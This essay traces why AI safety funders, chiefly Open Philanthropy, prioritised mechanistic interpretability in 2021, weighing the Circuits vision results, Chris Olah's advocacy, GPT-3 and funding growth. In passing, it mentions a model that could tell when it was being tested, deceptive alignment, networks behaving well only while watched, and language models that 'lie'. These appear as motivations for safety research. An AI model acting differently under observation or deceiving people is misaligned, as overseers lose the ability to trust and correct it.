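*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. In that work, adjusting the model's activity along a chosen direction had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become a convert to probes, "a really simple, really boring technique". His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious form of the research was "probably dead", though the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

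*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new approach, arguing that when researchers have to beat simple methods on a measured task, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it leads to understanding. The criticism has some force, because the curve circuits would have failed such a test in 2021. But the autoencoder experiments show how long researchers can mistake a promising result for a useful one when they don't have to compare their methods with simpler ones.

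Anthropic has kept the larger ambition. In 2025 Amodei set the company the goal of making interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly that within five to ten years it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. The company's lens is still some way from that. Its developers say it captures a model's reasoning only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form it misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

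## How much did the vision results drive the new priority?

When funders made interpretability a priority in 2021, they had far less evidence than exists now, and most of it concerned vision models. The vision results clearly influenced which kind of interpretability funders asked for. They probably also helped turn interpretability from a supporting topic into a named priority, but there is little sign that they increased the total amount of money available.

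Nobody can give the vision results an exact share of the credit, because the effect of each cause depended on the others. A funder has reason to support research only if success would matter and the research might succeed. As an invented example, suppose a funder values a full understanding of neural networks at 100 and thinks research has a 1% chance of achieving it. New results that raise the chance to 5% would raise the value of the research from 1 to 5. But a funder with no worries about AI might value that understanding at close to 0, and then results about curve detectors would make little difference. It is more useful to ask what would probably have happened without the vision results.

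### What the participants said

The best testimony is Paul Christiano's *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, posted a week after Olah's text appeared. He wrote that he was significantly more interested in mechanistic interpretability, and more optimistic about it, than four years earlier, and that Olah deserved "a lot of epistemic credit" for championing it in the meantime.

Christiano cared about interpretability because he was very scared that a powerful AI would deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. He had been working on AI safety since at least 2016, when he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so what had changed was probably his view of what interpretability research could achieve rather than that fear. He named the Circuits thread as probably the best example of the work that excited him, and the hand-written curve detectors as its most exciting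 part.

This is good evidence that the vision work changed an informed person's mind, but it doesn't show how much the Circuits thread contributed. The four-year period Christiano described began in late 2017, more than two years before the thread did, and he did not say which results had changed his mind or when. He also called his thoughts "off-the-cuff" and himself "not at all an expert". Despite his new optimism, interpretability did not become the center of his own work. A month later, his report on eliciting latent knowledge discussed it mostly in an appendix.

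In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that one reason he studied circuits was to show that people could understand neural networks at all, and so convince society that the work was worth investing in. Many years earlier, a colleague he respected had told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah saw this as a fundamental disagreement, because someone who believes it has no reason to pursue interpretability as an approach to safety. So he tried to produce results that were "very objectively correct".

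Olah's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said he couldn't understand how anyone could look at the articles and think this wasn't legitimate research. But Wiblin was not deciding what to fund, and Olah's description of what he wanted the work to do is not evidence that it had succeeded.

In 2025, Amodei recalled that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that nobody could understand these models, and he described the vision work of 2014 to 2020 as the early era of mechanistic interpretability. When he and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they decided to make interpretability central to the company's direction and, "crucially", to focus it on language models.

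This order of events would fit with the vision results having convinced Anthropic's founders, although Amodei does not quite claim that they did. Olah was a co-founder, and a company that includes the leading researcher on a subject will probably work on it anyway. Anthropic's launch announcement is even weaker evidence, because it listed the vision work only to show what the team had done. Amodei was also trying to persuade others to invest in interpretability, so he had a reason to present its history as a series of successes.

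Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the request for proposals, posted Olah's case for interpretability without adding their own reasons for choosing the subject.

When Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016, Holden Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to know what sorts of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. The paper included a single question about interpretability, near the end. Five years later, Open Philanthropy made interpretability one of four directions in its request, so something had raised its standing in the meantime.

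### Did Open Philanthropy choose before Olah wrote?

The request's text on interpretability cites the Circuits thread as evidence that reverse engineering is possible. Olah, who had led that research, wrote the text, so the citations show how he argued for his own approach but not why Open Philanthropy accepted the argument. If Open Philanthropy's staff had written the text, it would be close to a statement that the vision results had persuaded them.

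The dates provide a little evidence. Open Philanthropy had already included interpretability in the draft it circulated in August 2021, so its staff had settled on the subject more than two months before they posted Olah's text.

They may not have settled on the new priority before hearing from Olah. He may already have been working on the text in August, and the draft's summary used ideas from the Circuits thread, so he or someone familiar with his work had probably influenced it.

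Olah had also known the funder, Open Philanthropy, for years. It spoke with him, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt in March 2015 as part of an investigation of machine learning (Open Philanthropy, 2015). They discussed, among other things, research goals that industry and other funders neglected. By 2016, all three were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, along with Christiano, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016). Karnofsky called the four "friends and technical advisors".

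Christiano has long-standing ties to both Olah and the funder, so his testimony isn't independent, though it may well be sincere and accurate. Those ties also mean that Open Philanthropy could have heard about the vision results before they were published. Olah's team had found the dog circuit by November 2019, four months before the Circuits thread began.

The safety case for interpretability was also mostly in place by then. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes auditing as the main benefit and reports that Olah's team was already working on model diffing, one of the projects he suggested to Open Philanthropy's applicants two years later. The Circuits thread added to this case by giving Olah detailed public evidence that very strong interpretability was possible, the step that most people in AI safety doubted.

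Critch gave interpretability a joint top score in November 2020 without citing anything from the Circuits thread, so it would probably have appeared on some lists of safety priorities in 2021 even if Olah's team had found nothing. But Open Philanthropy seems less likely to have devoted a quarter of its request to reverse engineering if nobody had yet reverse engineered any part of a neural network.

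### Which kind of interpretability?

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who both study language models, tell the history from outside the safety community. They describe a field that had been studying these models since well before Anthropic existed. By 2016, researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks. They used probes, studied single neurons, and examined attention patterns. In 2018 they held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at computational linguistics conferences. By 2020 interpretability had its own track at the field's main conference.

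A funder who only wanted to know what was happening inside GPT-3 could have started with these researchers. Olah instead drew most of the evidence in his text for Open Philanthropy from vision models, and the text's requirements ruled out ordinary probing, one of the older field's standard methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history helps explain why a few results about images were so influential. In 2020, they write, "machine learning" mostly meant image classification. Saphra found that, among papers from one of the leading machine learning conferences that year, more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Researchers could take a result about vision to be about neural networks in general, while a result about language looked like an application.

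In computer vision, "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a decision. Researchers were becoming more sceptical of these maps, and Olah has confirmed that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from them. When he called for research that turned parameters into algorithms, he was continuing a dispute that had begun in computer vision.

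There is a strong case that the vision results greatly influenced the kind of interpretability research Open Philanthropy asked for in 2021. Without them, it might still have asked for interpretability research, but probably of a different kind, such as better probes or the readable models that Critch favoured. No other work had provided comparable evidence that a person could work out part of a network's algorithm and reimplement it by hand.

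The vision results had less influence over what Open Philanthropy eventually paid for; older research on language models supplied both methods and people. Open Philanthropy later funded Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP. It also supported Meng and colleagues, who located facts in GPT-2 with a technique now called activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace that technique to two papers from 2020, one of them led by Atticus Geiger, whose group Open Philanthropy funded in 2024.

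It had become hard to say which work was mechanistic. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that he credited with the technique. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" sometimes describes who wrote a paper more than what is in it. The later spread of the label is therefore poor evidence that Olah's methods spread with it.

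Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's researchers with a real advance. Others had already described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. One would expect this kind of result from people who had learned to look for circuits in vision models. Overall, though, Saphra and Wiegreffe think that once the new community moved to language, its goals and methods directly continued existing research.

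### Worry about deception

If worry about deceptive alignment were the main cause, people who favoured interpretability would cite it as their reason, and people without the worry would be less interested. Much of this matches what happened. Christiano's main argument was that a reasonably complete account of how a network was thinking would show whether it behaved well only because people were watching. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a forum essay, argues that transparency research seems broadly useful, if not necessary, for solving inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

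According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many newcomers to interpretability came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, and often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk. The vision results play little part in this account of recruitment.

Worry about deceptive models explains why safety funders wanted to see inside models more than most machine learning researchers did, but it doesn't explain why they had come to think this was possible. Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019 but judged that methods for inspecting models were out of reach. Someone who shared both opinions would have looked for a different solution. Critch and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also described uses for interpretability that did not depend on a model deceiving anyone.

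### The arrival of GPT-3

GPT-3 fits the timing better. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* records that GPT-3's release in 2020 led to further discussion of safety. If GPT-3 were the main cause, the new priority should have appeared soon after the release and focused on language models.

All five safety questions in Olah's text for Open Philanthropy were mainly about language models, and Anthropic moved the Circuits approach to language in its first year. In his 2021 interview, Olah gave an example of a safety problem that curve detectors could not have provided. He said that language models would "sometimes lie to you", because they gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly when asked differently. He called this a small-scale version of a system that can do what people want but is pursuing some other goal.

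However, GPT-3 was just as good a reason to work on other things. Ajeya Cotra used it to argue for research on human feedback, which Open Philanthropy's request for proposals listed as a separate research direction. A funder responding only to GPT-3 also probably wouldn't have taken its examples of good interpretability research from work on a 2014 image classifier. GPT-3 made the problem more urgent and changed which models researchers wanted to study, but the method they first tried came from the Circuits thread.

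### One persuasive advocate

Interpretability became a priority where Olah had influence and lagged elsewhere, roughly as we would expect if his advocacy were the main cause. He advised Open Philanthropy and wrote its text on interpretability, and he co-founded Anthropic. Among the other organizations, Redwood Research began with a classifier for fictional injuries, the Alignment Research Center began with theory, and DeepMind's study of AlphaZero relied on probes.

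Olah was also unusually good at reaching people. Wiblin said that Olah's blog posts and Twitter threads had attracted millions of readers, and that a survey had found him to be among the people the podcast's subscribers followed most.

But he had been able to talk to Open Philanthropy since 2015, and it had not made interpretability a priority. In 2016 he was a lead author of the best-known AI safety agenda, which did not include interpretability among its main problems. He may not have tried to persuade anyone, but if persuasion alone had been enough, the priority would more likely have come earlier. By 2021 he had much more to show, including a working copy of part of a network.

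The effects of Olah's advocacy and the vision results are hard to separate because people nearly always encountered them together. The most useful evidence would come from people who were impressed by the results but had no close connection to him. Larks, the reviewer who was surprised that anyone could rebuild part of a network, may be one. Saphra and Wiegreffe are better examples because they criticise the movement that grew out of his work. They report complaints from language researchers that its members ignored earlier papers and reinvented existing tools, yet they call its approach "crucial and novel within computer vision". This suggests that the results impressed people on their own merits, although Olah was needed to bring them to a funder's attention.

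### A subject academics could join

Interpretability might have appealed to funders because university researchers could do it cheaply. If so, we would expect its advocates to have made this argument, the money to have gone to universities, and academics to have taken up the work quickly.

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah had argued by 2019 that interpretability would let researchers stay relevant outside the relatively few laboratories that could afford to train the largest models. He expected these researchers to get impressive results within a few years, and thought the work would suit people who valued traditional science. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated circuits and would find experiments on neural networks much easier to run.

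He thought the main obstacle was that interpretability work did little for a researcher's career. Machine learning departments mostly rewarded conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark, and explaining an existing network does not set one. He had founded *Distill* partly to give such work the standing of a journal article.

Most of the money went to universities, but academics were slow to adopt the approach. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the new interpretability community existed.

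When the two groups met, they clashed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly reports that language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering old methods, and that the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. It also says that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe thought language researchers were increasingly embracing it. The rush of academics came too late to explain a decision made in 2021. The subject's low cost helps explain why Open Philanthropy could find university researchers to fund, but the funder had to look partly among people who already did other kinds of interpretability.

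### More money for everything

If growth in available money were the main cause, funding should have risen across AI safety, with no special increase for interpretability. The grants fit this pattern quite well. *Timeline of AI safety* describes a funding system that was already maturing in 2020, with Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund making large grants to established organisations. In the year to late 2021, most of Open Philanthropy's AI spending went to a policy institute and a centre best known for research on human preferences.

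In the latest version of the list of 2022 grants, interpretability has a quarter of the recipients, slightly fewer than either truthful and honest AI or human feedback, neither of which owed much to vision models. If the Circuits thread had persuaded Open Philanthropy to put unusual amounts of money into interpretability, it would probably stand out from the other directions. It doesn't stand out by number of recipients, but this is a rough comparison, and the missing grant sizes could change this conclusion.

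Lack of money may not have been the main obstacle beforehand. In 2019 Olah thought that neuroscientists and biologists who switched to interpretability could get funding. A larger budget also can't explain why Open Philanthropy spent part of it on interpretability, or why it asked for reverse engineering in particular.

The vision results could still have affected funding indirectly, by helping to create a community that later attracted more of it. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe named several charities that had together given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. They thought some of this money could disappear if the alignment community lost faith in the research.
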